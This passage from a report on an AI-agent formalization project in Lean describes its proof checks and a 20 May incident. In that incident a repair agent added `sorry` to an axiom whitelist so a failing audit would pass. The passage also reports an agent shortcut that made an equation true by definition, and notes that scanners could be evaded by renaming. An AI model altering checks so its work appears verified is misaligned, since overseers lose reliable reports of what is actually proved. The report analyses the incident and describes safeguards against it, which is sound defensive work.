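| Hypothesis scanner | Hypotheses that resemble the theorem's conclusion | 26 April | Report only until 11 May, then the check fails |
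| Review of helper structures | Structures that may store unproved steps | 9 May | Maintainers block the change |
| Proof-debt scanner | Names such as `Bridge`, `Package` or `Assumptions` in theorems from the paper | 11 May | The check fails, from that night |
| Blueprint audit | Signs of missing work in theorems marked complete | 20 May | Report for review, with an optional blocking mode |

The axiom audit was the first of the five checks. After an automated issue tracker flagged a theorem that depended on `sorryAx`, the project withdrew the change that had introduced the placeholder, made the unproved result an explicit hypothesis, and added the audit. The audit could not detect that hypothesis, so the other four checks and reviewers who compared the Lean statements with the paper had to cover such gaps. The finished theorem does not depend on the assumed result.

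The scanners for hypotheses and names are crude. For example, an agent could satisfy the proof-debt scanner by choosing a different name. Lu and colleagues later ran the final version of that scanner on older copies of the project and found 63 suspicious declarations on 6 May and none after 11 May, the day the scanner came into use. The drop coincided with real repairs, including the restored statement of the self-improvement theorem, but renaming declarations would also have lowered the count.

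AI reviewers also read each proposed change, with mixed results. One questioned a construction on an unrelated one-dimensional space. The construction satisfied the formal statement but was useless to the rest of the proof, and the project merged the change anyway. Reviewers took 29 days to object to another shortcut, in which an agent defined one side of an equation as the other, so the equation held by definition.

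### The edited axiom list

On 20 May the self-improvement theorem depended on a lemma that still contained a `sorry`. The project was openly tracking this placeholder as unfinished work, but the axiom audit did not allow the theorem to depend on it, so the build failed. During an automated repair session, an agent edited the audit file to make the check pass, adding `sorry` to the expected axioms of the self-improvement theorem and a related theorem.

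Another audit detected the edit fourteen minutes later. A later commit restored both lists to the standard axioms and proved the missing lemma. The project merged the work that day with the strict check in place, so the altered lists never reached the main version. Lu and colleagues found no other recorded case of an agent relaxing these lists in the history of 2,778 commits.

The edited lists accurately showed that both theorems depended on `sorryAx` at the time. But the lists were meant to state which axioms the project would accept, and the agent had changed them to match the axioms the theorems used. After such an edit, the audit passes because its list of accepted axioms already includes the placeholder. Only a check outside the audit, such as a review of the changed file, can detect the problem.

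The agent could also have proved the lemma, as the later commit did, or left the check failing. By June, at least, the project's repair workflow stopped after five consecutive automatic repairs and passed the problem to the maintainers. The repair instructions told agents to isolate a mathematical obstacle instead of weakening a theorem's statement. Editing the axiom list did not break that rule, because it left every statement unchanged.

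This was a general agent whose task was to repair a failing build. Lu and colleagues were not training it, so the case shows that an agent may change a check when it can edit the check's files, but not why. The agent's underlying model may have learned the behaviour from rewards for passing tests in ordinary programming, or the agent may have treated the list as one more file to update. By contrast, the verifier for DeepSeek's 7B model had given full rewards during training to the kind of proof the model later produced.

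The damage from the edit would probably have been limited even if it had not been discovered quickly. The main theorem depends on the self-improvement theorem and has its own entry in the final audit, and that entry would still have shown a remaining `sorryAx`. But other agents could meanwhile have built on a theorem that appeared to have passed the audit.

### Keeping the whitelist out of reach

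The audit was not protected from the agent because its lists were in the same branch, or working copy of the project, that the agent was repairing. The audit therefore checked the agent's work against the agent's own version of the whitelist. Lu and colleagues describe a better arrangement for their AI reviewers, whose instructions always come from the protected main version. An agent can propose new instructions, but the reviewers use the old ones to judge the proposal.

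An axiom audit can work the same way, taking the compiled theorem from the agent's branch and the permitted axioms from somewhere the agent cannot write. The names of the theorems to check should also come from there, since an agent that could remove a theorem from the audit could avoid the check without changing any axioms. For the same reason, the agent should not be able to edit the audit program or the script that starts it.

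*Comparator* makes this separation easy because its configuration file contains both the theorem names and the permitted axioms. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, uses it for agents that write several files. Each agent receives a disposable copy of a workspace in which the target theorems end in `sorry`. The agent can read the trusted statements and the configuration, and can add its own lemmas and definitions. Only its submission file and an optional folder of supporting files count as its work, so adding `sorryAx` to the configuration in its copy would not affect the grading.

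The MIP* = RE project added a similar check in July. A separate repository has one file containing the main theorem and all the definitions it needs, with `sorry` as the proof. Comparator checks the library's proof against this file. A coauthor of the original mathematical paper also compared the formal statement with the published theorem, which comparator could not do.

A long project cannot simply forbid agents to change its checks. Between mid-April and mid-May, Lu and colleagues merged 74 changes to their instructions, review prompts and automated checks, and language models wrote all the commits. If agents could not have proposed such changes, people would have had to write every new scanner. The safer rule is to propose each change to a check separately, review it under the existing checks, and apply it only to later work. Under that rule, the agent on 20 May could still have proposed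 allowing the placeholder, but its repair would have kept failing.
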